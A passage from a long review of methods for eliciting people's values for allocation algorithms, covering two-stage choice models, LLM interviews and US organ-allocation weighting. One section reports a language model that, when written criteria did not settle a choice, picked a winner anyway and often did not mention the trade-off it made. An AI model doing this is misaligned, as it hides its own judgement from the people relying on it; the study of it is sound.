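With normal noise of standard deviation 1 on the difference in scores, the person picks A 84% of the time, but the weighted sum predicts 40%. The weighted sum gives B points for a second dependant and for six years of waiting, neither of which matters to this person. The two-stage model can learn from the person's answers that these don't matter. If the person usually favours a patient with one dependant over an otherwise identical patient with none, but splits evenly between one dependant and two, the best fit gives one and two dependants the same points.

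### People the model doesn't fit

Cousins and colleagues prove that the basic form, without a switch, follows from a few conditions on a person's choices. The order in which the patients appear must not matter. The choice between A and C must follow from the choices between A and B and between B and C. The effect of changing two features together must follow from the effects of changing each one alone. A technical condition also requires every probability between 0 and 1 to occur for some pair. A stakeholder could discuss most of these conditions without understanding the formula, so they are useful for checking whether the model suits them.

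The second condition fails for some people who ignore small differences. Suppose someone favours the patient who has waited longer, but decides by life gained when the waits differ by two years or less. X has waited 6 years and would gain 10, Y has waited 4 and would gain 15, and Z has waited 2 and would gain 20. This person picks Y over X and Z over Y, because each pair's waits differ by only two years. But X has waited four years longer than Z, so this person picks X over Z. No model that gives each patient a score can reproduce all three choices.

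The two-stage model can only approximate rules about small differences between patients, because its editing rules apply to one patient at a time. Seven of the 20 interviewees described such a rule, making it one of the most common shortcuts that inspired the model. An allocation system may be better off without these rules, because they can produce cycles (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A) that a hospital can't turn into a ranking. But the model would not reproduce the reasoning of the interviewees who use them.

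### Accuracy on real and simulated people

Cousins and colleagues tested the model on the kidney choices that Boerstler and colleagues had collected. After removing the repeated pairs and careless sessions, they had more than 300 answers per person on average. They also simulated five people who followed rules like those in the interviews. The table shows average held-out accuracy.

| Model | 15 people, four features | 40 people, five features | Five simulated people |
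|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Weighted sum (logistic) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Small neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

The two-stage model did about as well as the weighted sum on real people. Its four-point lead on simulated people is less impressive, because the researchers had programmed them to use shortcuts. It beat both the weighted sum and the neural network for four of the five simulated people. The exception was one who counted how many features favoured each patient, which is again a rule about the pair.

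The models may have tied on real data for several reasons. Most features had only three possible values, which left little room for a curve to differ from a straight line. Random inconsistency may also have kept every model from going much above 90%. People's real choices may also be closer to a weighted sum than their explanations suggest, and P17's remark about waiting time may be an example. Accuracy alone can't show which of these reasons apply.

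One participant's fitted model suggested that having one dependant instead of none mattered far more to them than having two instead of one, that life gained mattered only for patients with no dependants, and that past crimes hardly mattered. The model predicted 78% of the participant's held-out answers, compared with 76% for the weighted sum. This gap is smaller than the variation between random splits of the data, which was about four or five points. The researchers worked from recorded choices, so the participant had no chance to say whether this was how they reasoned.

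### Whether copying the steps earns endorsement

Nobody has yet shown people their own two-stage model and asked whether they endorse it. Cousins and colleagues say that user studies are still needed to test whether people understand and trust these models. The evidence so far comes from asking people about imaginary systems and from experiments with other kinds of AI.

Survey evidence suggests that many people would like a model that reasons as people do. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 150 people in the US to choose between three equally accurate AIs for 16 kinds of task. One explained its reasoning and was designed to think like "a thoughtful, informed person". Another explained its reasoning, which could feel "unfamiliar or foreign", and the third couldn't explain itself. A clear majority preferred the first in five areas, including medical allocation and advice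 on moral dilemmas. For kidney allocation and self-driving cars, more than a quarter thought it essential that the AI decide as they would with enough time and information.

The descriptions may have influenced the result, since few people would want a life-or-death decision made with reasoning described as foreign. A model can also reason like a thoughtful person without reasoning like the respondent. P18 might think a model that counts every dependant is thoughtful and still disagree with it.

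In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that separated agreement on decisions from agreement on reasons. They measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire and built three AI advisors for each person. The first recommended the option that matched the person's values and gave reasons based on those values. The second recommended the same option for other reasons. The third used the person's values to argue for the opposite option.

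Across eight everyday dilemmas, people most often wanted to ask the advisor that shared their reasons but not their decision (40% of choices). The advisor that shared both got 31%, and the one that shared only the decision got 29%. When people considered letting an advisor act for them on a new task, they refused all three 38% of the time and split their other choices almost evenly among them. This suggests that people value shared reasons less in a delegate, such as an allocation algorithm, than in an advisor.

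An important weakness of the experiment as evidence about learned models is that Park and colleagues inferred the favoured option from the questionnaire and never asked people what they would do themselves. Some people may have chosen the "opposite" advisor because they agreed with its recommendation.

Even if people accepted a two-stage model, the explanation itself might have persuaded them. In an experiment in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), people made decisions with advice from an AI that they knew lacked an important piece of information. They agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when they saw only its advice and 81.3% when they also saw a brief account of its reasoning.

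A model that lists a person's apparent rules in plain steps could have the same effect, especially on people who, like many interviewees, had not worked out their rules before. It is also unclear which steps a model should copy. P14 narrowed a painful choice down to a few features to get through it, which an algorithm does not need to do. In an earlier version of their paper, Cousins and colleagues write that a model should not reproduce shortcuts caused by fatigue or by how a question is framed. They suggest using the fitted model to find those shortcuts and replacing them with rules the person prefers.

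To test whether people endorse the models learned from their answers, a study would therefore need to show each person several unlabelled models, including their own two-stage model, a weighted sum fitted to the same answers, and someone else's two-stage model. The last is a control that the shift-work study lacked.

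## Tests of methods that combine choices with stated rules

Choices don't show why a person made them. In the kidney interviews, for instance, people took a patient's drinking into account for different reasons, and a sentence of explanation would distinguish those reasons. Stated rules can also be incomplete, since someone who says that need and distance both matter hasn't said how much extra driving is justified to reach a poorer neighbourhood.

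Researchers have tried to collect both choices and stated rules. Some ask people to write a reason next to each choice. Others let people describe a rule in ordinary language, sometimes in an interview with a language model, and then have a language model apply it. A person can also list the criteria and use a few comparisons to set their weights, or correct what a program has inferred from their choices. In the food donation study, the volunteer V1 did something similar by hand, moving between comparisons and a points rule.

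### Reasons written next to choices

In *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) used data from a consultation on energy policy in Súdwest-Fryslân, a Dutch municipality. Each of 1,376 participants divided 100 points among six policies, and 876 of them explained at least one of their allocations in writing. Four annotators had marked the values mentioned in each explanation. The researchers kept the five most common values (cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation, and self-determination) and tried to work out how each participant ranked them.

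The ranking from choices alone uses a table that links a policy to a value if participants connected the two in at least 20 explanations overall. Each value's score is the sum of the points a person gives to the policies linked to it. For example, if someone gives 30 points to letting the market decide and 10, 20, 20 and 20 to four other policies, the scores are 100 for cost-effectiveness, 80 for cooperation, 70 for nature, 60 for leadership and 30 for self-determination.

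If the written explanation conflicts with this ranking, the explanation takes precedence. For example, a person might justify the 30 market points only by writing that companies and residents should work together. The program then treats cost-effectiveness as irrelevant to that choice and subtracts the 30 points from its score, so cooperation leads by 80 to 70. A second rule handles conflicts between a person's explanations for different policies, and a third uses explanations only to break ties.

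The justification for inferring people's values from their explanations comes from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who argues that people who value something treat it as a reason when they deliberate. A value that influenced a choice should then appear in the explanation. But someone who writes one short line may omit a higher-ranked value because it seemed too obvious to mention. Nisbett and Wilson's experiments also suggest that some explanations contain reasons that merely sound plausible.

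To test the rules, two evaluators read the choices and explanations of a sample of participants and judged which of two values each person ranked higher. Where the evaluators agreed, the combined rules matched their judgements 2.64 times as often as the ranking from choices alone. But the choices-only ranking was a weak baseline. It put cost-effectiveness first for everyone, because the table linked that value to all six policies. Counting how often a person mentioned each value did almost as well as the combined rules, so the choices added little. The evaluators had also read the explanations, which favoured any method that relied on them. They agreed with each other on only 122 of the 269 questions that both answered, and nobody asked the participants which value they ranked higher.

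Liscio and colleagues want to ask people about conflicts between their choices and their explanations, so that each person could point out a misreading, add a reason or change the choice. Since few people have time for this, the researchers proposed starting with those whose choices and explanations disagree most. In a simulation that used annotators' labels in place of people's replies, this worked no better than approaching people at random. The program tended to pick people who had written very little, so a large disagreement was often due to a short explanation rather than a real conflict.

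### General priorities and specific requests

How much a person's words add to the information in their choices depends on how specific the words are. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1,396 people who had rated how important seven qualities, such as factuality and creativity, were to them in an AI response. The same people then rated 29,347 responses from 21 language models, usually seeing several responses to the same question.

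People who gave a quality higher priority favoured models that other participants considered strong on it. But their priorities did little to predict which concrete features of the text they favoured. Features that the survey did not ask about, including length and formatting, were at least as closely related to the ratings as the researchers' text measures of the seven qualities. Specific comments were more useful. For example, people who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, even when they had made the request in an earlier conversation.

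By analogy, a food charity would probably learn less from "fairness matters most to me" than from "don't send the same pantry three donations in a week". The difference may be smaller for an allocation algorithm, because a stakeholder who says travel time matters is naming a feature the algorithm records.

Even useful statements from people don't guarantee better predictions. In Chen and colleagues' study, people had a median of six conversations, too few to estimate their individual weights well. The largest improvement in held-out accuracy from any personal information was 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 points from a better model of the whole group.

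### Interviews by a language model

People who struggle to write a complete rule may find it easier to answer questions. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), Li, Tamkin and colleagues had GPT-4 interview people for up to five minutes. Depending on the group, GPT-4 invented cases for them to judge, asked yes-or-no questions or asked open questions. Others wrote a short paragraph about what they wanted. GPT-4 then used the transcript or paragraph to predict each person's judgements on new cases. The 388 participants worked on one of three tasks: choosing articles to read, deciding when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or deciding which email addresses a website should accept.

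Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than the written paragraph in all three tasks, and people found them no more demanding. In the bread task, the only moral one, the study was too small to rule out chance as the reason for the difference. For email addresses, the written paragraph led to slightly worse predictions than no information at all. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk and later accepted one ending in .edu. The people who wrote points rules for the food charity could also have written rules that didn't match their own choices.

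Part of the benefit may come from reflection. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024) cites consumer research in which people reported their preferences more accurately after reflecting on them. The results with GPT-4 may understate what an interview could achieve now, because the model is several generations old.

Once a person has a description, the language model still has to interpret it. In the experiment on comment filters by Wang and colleagues, the filters based on written descriptions caught the most unwanted comments. Participants wanted to remove 35 of their 100 test comments on average, and written descriptions caught about eight more of these than hand-written rules did. The two kinds of filter were equally accurate overall, so the descriptions must also have removed about eight more comments that the person wanted to keep. That may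 be acceptable to someone who wants to avoid abuse. In an allocation, where every wrong decision takes something from one recipient and gives it to another, overall accuracy matters more, and the descriptions had no advantage in overall accuracy.

The extra removals fit participants' reports that the language model tended to apply their words too broadly. One participant could not get it to separate minor insults from serious attacks. Others pasted in comments they wanted removed, but the filter sometimes let them through. When the results disappointed them, participants usually added new categories and left existing ones unchanged, because narrowing a description took more thought. Wang and colleagues suggest that a program could draft the wording from comments the person has labelled.

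### Correcting what the program inferred

A program can also tell people what it infers after each choice and let them correct it. In *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026), a language model listed reasons for choosing each option in many pairs and condensed them into ten named dimensions, such as privacy for moral dilemmas and emotional depth for films. Participants then made 20 choices, and after each one some of them saw the program's three main inferences in words. Someone who picked *The Color Purple* over the parody *Meet the Spartans*, for instance, might read that they love highly emotional films. One group could keep or delete each statement, and another could change its level on a five-step scale from "prefer to skip" to "love". The program used these corrections as a starting estimate of the person's weights, then adjusted it based on their choices.

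The table compares the corrected model with one fitted to the same choices without the corrections. Each group had about 150 people. Participants also saw a summary of each model and rated which described them better, on a six-point scale where positive numbers favour the corrected model.

| | Change in held-out accuracy | Preference for the corrected summary |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas, keep or delete | +4.5 points | +0.47 |
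| Moral dilemmas, change the level | +2.3 points | +0.64 |
| Films, keep or delete | −0.7 points | +1.07 |
| Films, change the level | +2.6 points | +1.37 |

The corrections helped most when the person had made only a few choices, and less as they made more. A stakeholder with time for ten comparisons therefore has more to gain from corrections than one who will answer a hundred.

The third row matters most for endorsement. People clearly preferred a summary of themselves that predicted their choices no better than the alternative. They may have preferred it simply because they recognised statements they had approved minutes earlier. Or the summary may have been right about their taste while the test measured something else, since the question was which film they would rather watch "right now", and someone who loves serious drama may want a comedy tonight.

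The two columns also describe slightly different versions of the model. Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated the accuracy figures afterwards with better-tuned settings, while the summaries came from the settings used during the session. At least for the dilemmas, the session settings relied on the corrections more heavily than was best for prediction. A summary that repeats people's own statements will probably please them even if it predicts little.

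### Comparisons that set the weights of written criteria

When a group has already agreed on its criteria, comparisons can be used only to set the weights. Suppose a charity's written policy says that travel time and poverty both count and says nothing else. The policy settles only cases in which one recipient is at least as good on both criteria and better on one. If a stakeholder then picks recipient A over recipient B from the earlier example, poverty must have less than 0.4 of the total weight. Under every weight that is still possible, a recipient who is 20 minutes closer beats one whose neighbourhood has a poverty rate 15 points higher. But if the recipient is only 10 minutes closer and the other's poverty rate is 30 points higher, the result depends on which of the remaining weights is used, so the policy still gives no answer.

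Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, tested this on existing records of 80 people who had compared pairs of chatbot responses. Each rater had scored the responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and had also said which was better overall. The researchers used each rater's overall choices in the first one, two, four or eight comparisons where the criteria favoured different responses to narrow down the weight that rater gave each criterion. They then tested these weights on 4,847 later judgements by the same people.

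The criteria alone, without weights, gave a different answer from the rater's in only 23 of 3,269 cases (0.7%) in which the rater had a clear preference. They gave no answer for 246 clear preferences. The table shows what the comparisons added.

| Comparisons per rater, at most | Extra cases decided | Wrong, where the rater had a clear preference | Raters whose answers fitted no set of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
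| 1 | 62 | 5 of 61 (8%) | 0 |
| 2 | 92 | 12 of 89 (13%) | 1 |
| 4 | 110 | 16 of 106 (15%) | 2 |
| 8 | 98 | 16 of 95 (17%) | 4 |

Four comparisons settled 106 of the 246 open cases (43%), but those were only 2.3% of all the test cases. The added decisions were wrong 15% of the time, about 20 times as often as the decisions that needed no weights. That error rate may still be close to the best possible, because the added cases were all contested, and in the kidney retest people gave their usual answer to a contested pair only about 87% of the time.

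Raising the limit from four comparisons to eight reduced the number of decisions. The method assumes that people never make mistakes, so one contradictory answer can leave no weights that fit, and the program then falls back on the criteria alone. A random utility model would have kept those raters' answers and treated the contradiction as noise. Most raters also didn't have eight suitable comparisons. At the highest limit, the 80 raters supplied 225 in total, fewer than three each on average.

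Weights can also be limited without asking anyone to compare cases. In a second dataset with four criteria, Pan and colleagues declared that each criterion should have between 20% and 40% of the total weight. This decided a similar share of extra cases (2.5%) with fewer errors (28 of 723, or 3.9%). The two results come from different data, so they don't show that declared limits are better. Such limits settle only the cases in which one response is better on three criteria and the other is better on the fourth, which are probably easier than most.

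The scores that go into the formula mattered much more than the weights. When the researchers replaced a rater's own scores on the three criteria with the average scores of three other raters, the formula's disagreement with that rater's overall choice rose from 0.6% to 28.8% on the same 2,707 cases. A food charity can measure travel time, so its stakeholders won't disagree about it. But if a written criterion is something like "urgent need", and someone else or a language model judges how urgent each case is, a stakeholder's carefully elicited weights may be of little use.

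### Stating priorities first

The researchers gave the raters in that test their criteria, but Flanigan and Si propose to let each person supply their own. The person first describes how the decision rule should and shouldn't behave, and a program turns each priority into a way of scoring whole rules. The person then answers comparisons, and each answer narrows the possible weights on the priorities, much as the choice between A and B narrowed the weight on poverty. After an answer, the program can prompt the person for a reason. If the reason contains a new priority, the program adds it to the list and reinterprets the earlier answers.

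This could correct the earlier misreading of the person who wanted a 52–48 split of the harm but seemed to want all of it to fall on group B. If a program already had the person's stated wish for a near-even split, it could calculate that this wish produces a slight lean towards B in every case. It would then interpret the same answers as a sign that the person gives weight to the split, and recommend a rule that comes close to it.

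The proposal doesn't overcome the inseparability result. Detecting a wish for a perfectly even split, for example, would still require a different kind of question, such as a comparison of two whole rules. Flanigan and Si therefore limit the method to priorities whose weights they can infer from answers about single cases.

Flanigan and Si have tested only part of this approach, and only in simulation. Their simulated people had one priority per feature, and the program was given all the priorities in advance. No study has yet asked real people for their priorities, turned their words into scores for whole rules, and checked whether the resulting model is accurate or whether people endorse it. Flanigan and Si write that empirical studies are needed on how to elicit priorities. They expect the translation from words to scores to be imprecise, and suggest that the program keep several possible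 interpretations and ask again when they would lead to different decisions.

Wojtowicz and colleagues' study offers indirect evidence, because its ten named dimensions resemble a list of priorities. Models restricted to these dimensions predicted choices 8.1 points better for dilemmas and 6.8 points better for films than models restricted to ten random directions in the same data. Random directions are a weak baseline, but the result suggests that a short list of meaningful considerations can replace thousands of raw features. However, a language model wrote the list, and it was the same for everyone.

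Flanigan and Si also assume that a person's most important priorities will come up most readily. The kidney interviews cast some doubt on this, since some people changed their minds partway through about which features should count. The finding about requests for shorter answers suggests that asking "why" after a concrete case may bring out more than asking for general priorities at the start, so the follow-up questions could be the most valuable part of the proposal.

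### When the language model supplies the view

Any method in which a language model asks the questions, writes the rules or applies them could record the model's view as the person's. The clearest evidence is about applying rules. Pan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1-sol, a recent OpenAI model, pairs of responses in which each was better on some of five criteria. The instructions didn't say how to trade the criteria off, and the model was free to answer that they didn't determine a winner. It picked one anyway in 176 of 400 trials. When it picked one, it always chose the response that was better on more criteria, if there was one. In 119 of the 176 trials, it didn't mention the trade-off it had made.

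Counting how many criteria favor each option gives the criteria equal weight, which a stakeholder may not want. Someone who wrote "consider travel time, poverty and time since the last donation" could agree with that sentence on rereading it and still not learn that two small advantages had outweighed one large one. When the instructions told the model not to pick a winner in such conflicts, it did not pick one in any of the 400 trials.

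That instruction worked less well on ordinary chatbot responses, where the model also had to judge the criteria. On pairs that four human raters had unanimously scored as conflicts, the model named a winner in 16 of 45 trials because its own scores showed no conflict. A written rule against hidden trade-offs can therefore fail when the model judges a case differently from the human raters.

The influence is harder to detect during an interview. Li and colleagues checked for it by comparing people whom GPT-4 had interviewed with people who had written a paragraph by themselves. Similar shares of both groups said yes to each test question, so the interviews had apparently not moved opinions. However, the check could only detect a change in these shares, so it would miss an influence that pushed similar numbers of people in opposite directions. With 20 to 30 people per method on each task, chance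 could also hide a shift of ten percentage points on any single question.

A related worry is that participants in the film study endorsed summaries that did not improve predictions. Each statement came with a level already selected, as on the Moral Machine's sliders, and participants may have stayed near it. A researcher could measure this effect by giving some participants statements with the opposite meaning and counting how many they correct. If they left a large share of the false statements uncorrected, their approval of the true ones would be weak evidence of agreement.

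Flanigan and Si recommend using a language model only as an interface that helps a person put priorities into words. A separate, readable model would hold the priorities and weights, which the person could inspect and correct. Writing down the weights would expose hidden trade-offs like the ones GPT-6.1-sol made. The interface would still influence the person through its choice of questions and its phrasing of half-formed thoughts, and a person with no settled view may accept the first phrasing it offers.

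## Records of organisations that set allocation weights

The experiments used imaginary kidney patients, so a model that misrepresented someone's views did not affect who received an organ. In the United States, weights that patients and professionals helped to choose have affected real transplants since March 2023, when a points score began to set the order in which patients get offers of donor lungs. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which makes the country's allocation rules, calls this approach *continuous distribution*. The score adds up points for each patient's characteristics, whereas the older rules sorted patients into classes with hard boundaries, such as inside or outside a circle around the donor hospital.

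To help choose the weights, OPTN asked patients and professionals to compare the goals of allocation in pairs. It then published its committees' discussions of the answers.

### Comparing criteria instead of cases

OPTN used the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), which Thomas Saaty set out in a 1980 book. Participants compare two criteria at a time, such as medical urgency and survival after the transplant, and rate how much more important one is than the other, from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). They never choose between two patients. AHP weights are closer to an explicit rule than to a learned model, because participants state the ratios between weights and the calculation only reconciles them.

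Suppose someone says that urgency is twice as important as survival, and that survival is three times as important as placement efficiency, meaning how easily the organ can reach the patient's hospital. If they also say that urgency is six times as important as efficiency, their answers are consistent, and the weights are in the ratio 6:3:1, or 60%, 30% and 10%.

Now suppose the person contradicts themselves and says that efficiency is twice as important as urgency. Each number in the table shows how many times as important the row's criterion is as the column's.

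| | Urgency | Survival | Efficiency | Cube root of the row's product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 1.00 | 33% |
| Survival | 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 1.14 | 38% |
| Efficiency | 2 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.87 | 29% |

Survival now has the largest weight, although the person said urgency mattered twice as much. The three weights are also nearly equal, so a careless participant can look like someone with balanced views.

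The *consistency ratio* flags such cases. It starts from the table's largest eigenvalue, λ, which equals the number of criteria, *n*, when the answers fit together perfectly and exceeds it otherwise:

consistency ratio = [(λ − *n*)/(*n* − 1)] / *R*

*R* is the average value of the bracketed term for tables filled in at random, about 0.58 for three criteria. In the example λ is 3.73, so the ratio is 0.36/0.58, or 0.63. Analysts usually ask people to reconsider their comparisons if the ratio is above 0.1. A milder inconsistency, such as calling urgency three times as important as efficiency instead of six times, gives a ratio of 0.05, which is below that threshold.

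The ratio shows that the answers conflict but not which one is wrong. It can also flag someone whose views are consistent. A person who thinks urgency is five times as important as survival, and survival five times as important as efficiency, should rate urgency 25 times as important as efficiency. The scale stops at 9, so their ratio is 0.101, just over the limit. A low ratio also doesn't show that the person had the right ranges in mind, which caused trouble in the lung exercise.

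### Who weighed the goals for lungs

Nearly 200 people took part between 4 August and 1 October 2020. According to OPTN's (2020) summary of the lung committee's meeting on 15 October, 44% of them worked in transplant hospitals and 31% were patients, a group that included relatives, living donors and donors' families. Many of the patients lived around Washington, D.C., because a committee member from that region had encouraged them to join. Staff of organ recovery organisations gave placement efficiency more weight than most groups did. OPTN staff said that informed participants mattered more than a large sample. That is reasonable for gathering arguments, but the averages describe only the participants.

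The committee's members did the same exercise. Staff also estimated the weights implied by the existing rules by fitting a model to thousands of past ranked lists of patients. UNOS, the non-profit that ran the network under contract, calls this revealed preference analysis. Like a learned model of a person, this learned model of an institution is inaccurate when its formula is wrong. Its weighted sum can only approximate rules with hard boundaries.

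By this estimate, placement efficiency had 81% of the weight in the old rules. The committee gave it 9% and the community 10%. OPTN planned to discuss the gaps between the three sets of weights, so the exercise served partly to show the committee how far its rules were from its stated priorities.

### What the weights meant in miles

Before the committee repeated the exercise, staff converted the weights into *exchange rates*. Dividing the points for a day of survival by the points for a mile of distance gives the number of miles a lung would travel in exchange for that day. The table uses figures in nautical miles that OPTN (2020) recorded at the meeting on 21 October.

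| | Old rules | Committee | Community |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day less of expected survival without a transplant | 1.2 | 47 | 27.2 |
| One day more of expected survival after a transplant | 0.6 | 16.9 | 29.5 |

Under either new set of weights, a child anywhere in the country would also rank above an otherwise identical adult at the donor hospital.

One member found the distances unsettling and said their answers would have been different if the comparisons had included numbers. Other stated weights have the same range problem. A person rating "efficiency" has to guess whether it means a short drive against a longer one or a short drive against a flight across the country. UNOS staff had considered asking people to choose between detailed cases, but believed that this works less well with patients. Some patients still found the simpler questions stressful and felt they were playing God.

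The word "survival" caused a similar problem. OPTN defined it as surviving the first year after the transplant, but many participants wrote comments about living longer than that. Committee members had answered with one year in mind and would have answered differently about long-term survival. The chair said that one-year survival does little to separate candidates because nearly all recipients live that long. The committee had valued urgency over survival by about three to one, while the community weighed them about equally, and some of that difference may have come from different understandings of "survival".

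Staff told the members that the numbers weren't binding. The members debated the pairs and took informal polls. In one, 13 of 15 favoured priority for children over medical urgency. One member had doubted that children should rank above others, because their survival is often poor. Others replied that a 50-year-old has already had 50 years of life. The weights therefore reflect debate as well as the members' initial answers, and the records don't separate the two.

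### The adopted score

Miller and Alcorn's *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (2021) is the proposal presented to OPTN's board that December. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) gives the resulting weights and the revised ones now in force.

| | Old rules (estimated) | Committee, 2020 | Community, 2020 | Adopted | Since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placement efficiency | 81% | 9% | 10% | 10% | 15% |
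| Patients under 18 | 4% | 26% | 22% | 20% | 18.9% |
| Urgency, as a share of urgency and survival together | 67% | 74% | 47% | 50% | 50% |

The adopted weights for efficiency and age were close to both sets of answers and very far from the old rules. The adopted weight for urgency was close to the community's answers and far from the committee's first answers. But the adopted score counts survival over five years instead of one, so either the community's view or the new definition could explain why the committee departed from its first answers.

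Equal weights for urgency and survival don't make a day before the transplant worth the same as a day after it. For patients aged 12 or over, the adopted formulas were

urgency points = 25 × (25^(1 − *d*/365) − 1)/24

survival points = 25 × *s*/1826

where *d* is the number of days in the next year that the patient can expect to live without a transplant, and *s* is the number of days in the five years after one. A patient with no expected days gets 25 urgency points, one who can expect half the year gets about 4, and one who can expect the whole year gets none. For a patient close to death, losing one more day adds as many points as about 17 extra days after the transplant. For a patient who is almost certain to survive the year, it adds as many as about 0.7 of a day.

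The AHP answers had reduced this trade-off to a single ratio, 2.8 for the committee and 0.9 for the community. The curve is defensible, because a lost day is more alarming for someone with few days left. But the people who chose the curve influenced the ranking at least as much as those who chose the weights, and the public exercise covered only the weights.

### The 2026 change

Organ recovery organisations sometimes pass over people on the ranked list and offer a lung to somebody further down. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees OPTN, found that this had become more common since the new score began. On 20 November 2025, OPTN's board voted 30 to 2 to raise the weight on placement efficiency from 10% to 15% and reduce all other weights in proportion. This was an emergency measure to shorten journeys and make the list easier to follow.

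According to OPTN's (2025) summary of that meeting, the lung committee was unanimously uncomfortable with a change at that time. Skipping had already fallen almost to its earlier level, and the committee had only been able to do limited modelling. It voted 9 to 0, with three abstentions, that a 15% weight on efficiency was the most responsible option if the board insisted on acting, because deaths on the waiting list rose in the simulations at higher weights.

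The board also replaced the curve that turns distance into points, which matters more than the five extra percentage points. Under the published formulas, a patient 1,000 nautical miles from the donor used to get 1.25 points fewer than one 400 miles away, and now gets 9 points fewer.

Suppose two otherwise identical patients need a transplant. One can expect to live 91 days of the next year without it and is 1,000 miles away, while the other can expect 182 days and is 400 miles away. Under the 2023 score, the sicker patient ranked first by about 5.2 points. Since 7 May 2026, the closer patient has ranked first by about 2.9 points. Someone who knew only that the weight on efficiency had risen from 10% to 15% would probably not expect this reversal.

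The new weights came from simulations, a federal concern about compliance and a board vote, not from a new comparison exercise. Patients and relatives objected in the public comments that HRSA collected on its page *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*. Some wrote that the committee had unanimously opposed the change, a slightly stronger claim than the meeting summary supports. The American Society of Transplantation supported the aim of reducing skipped offers but noted that the proposal gave little information on how far the 2023 policy had caused them. According to the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), a patient group that urged people to comment, the comment period ended on 3 July 2026 and the board would then vote on whether to make the change permanent. Without such a vote, the change expires 12 months after taking effect.

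### Whether the lung weights worked

A February 2026 review, *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, reported that early analyses of the lung score showed more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list, with no drop in short-term survival. Patients with blood type O, and those whose immune systems reject most donors, were still at a disadvantage.

These are comparisons over time, because every US hospital switched to the score together and no group continued under the old rules. OPTN also corrected the points for blood type within seven months of the launch. Some of the improvement could come from changes in donor numbers or medical practice. Even if the score caused all of it, the result wouldn't show that AHP produced better weights than another method, because any score with a much lower weight on distance might have done as well.

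The records also contain little evidence of endorsement as this literature measures it. The exercise produced averages, and OPTN didn't show each participant a model of their own views and ask whether it was right. The member who disliked the distances came closest to such a test, and rejected the result. The public comments show strong feeling about the 2026 change, but people who write in usually have a complaint, and two letters share several identical paragraphs.

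### A kidney exercise without a kidney score

OPTN repeated the method for kidneys from January to March 2022. Larkin (2022), in *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise*, reports 431 participants, of whom 65% worked in transplant hospitals and 10% were patients. Eight criteria gave 28 pairs to compare. Each participant counted equally, so the overall average leaned towards the hospital professionals, who were the majority. Larkin therefore also calculated an average that gave six groups equal influence, in which about four members of the general public counted for as much as roughly 280 hospital professionals. Neither average is neutral, and the choice between them is separate from the choice of elicitation method.

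The kidney exercise was more concrete than the earlier one. It described each criterion as a kind of patient, such as "a very nearby candidate", illustrated by a short drive from the donor hospital. Four days after the exercise opened, OPTN changed that description to add that the other candidate was very far away and would need a long flight. People who had answered before the change had to imagine the far end of the range.

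Participants ranked medical urgency first, which here meant patients who had run out of ways to receive dialysis, and placement efficiency last. Their comments show why it was hard to give each factor a single weight. Several said that distance should count more for lower-quality kidneys, which tolerate long journeys badly, and one wanted a break-even distance. A weighted sum can reflect this only if it includes an interaction term between distance and kidney quality. Others said it made no sense to weigh children against patients with good expected survival, because children usually have good expected survival too. One participant opposed any weight on urgency because it was "very prone to gaming", which is a practical objection rather than a disagreement about values.

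Larkin told the kidney committee to read these comments alongside the ratings and not to treat the exercise as an opinion survey. The committee next asked for simulations of scores with different weights, which Larkin and White (2023) describe in *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata*. A team working with the committee then cut the time to simulate a year of allocation from more than six hours to about 15 seconds. According to *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy*, the team could then simulate thousands of policies, and committee members used a website to search for ones with the results they wanted. The community's weights became one input among several. Searching for policies by their results resembles the heart study, which asked people to judge the outcomes of whole systems.

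These weights haven't been used to allocate any organs for transplant. HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026) reports that the agency directed OPTN to pause related work on continuous distribution until OPTN had dealt with skipped offers.

### Points from hypothetical patients in New Zealand

New Zealand's public health system uses points to decide who gets elective surgery first. For several operations, including heart bypass surgery, groups of clinicians set the points by choosing between hypothetical patients, using a method called PAPRIKA that Paul Hansen and Franz Ombler developed there.

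Each question shows two patients who differ on only two criteria. One might have severe symptoms and a moderate risk of dying, and the other moderate symptoms and a high risk. If the clinicians favour the first, the step from moderate to severe symptoms must be worth more points than the step from moderate to high risk. Software removes every question whose answer follows from earlier ones, then finds points that satisfy all the answers. Because each level of a criterion has its own points, the points can rise unevenly from one level to the next, which the single AHP ratio can't express. Each question also shows both ends of each step, so the clinicians don't have to guess the range.

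Before drafting the criteria, the clinicians rank written descriptions of patients by clinical judgement alone. Once the points are set, they can check whether the score puts patients in an order that looks right, and they repeat questions to test reliability. OPTN's exercises had no equivalent check, although its lung committee could see how different weights reordered real lists of patients.

The check is not fully independent, because the clinicians who rank the descriptions also choose the criteria and answer the comparisons, and they can revise the criteria when the orders disagree. Agreement between the orders therefore shows that the points reflect that group's professional judgement, but not that the judgement is fair or that patients would share it. The clinicians also answer as a group, so a dissenting surgeon's view may not appear in the published points.

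### Weights given directly, by swings

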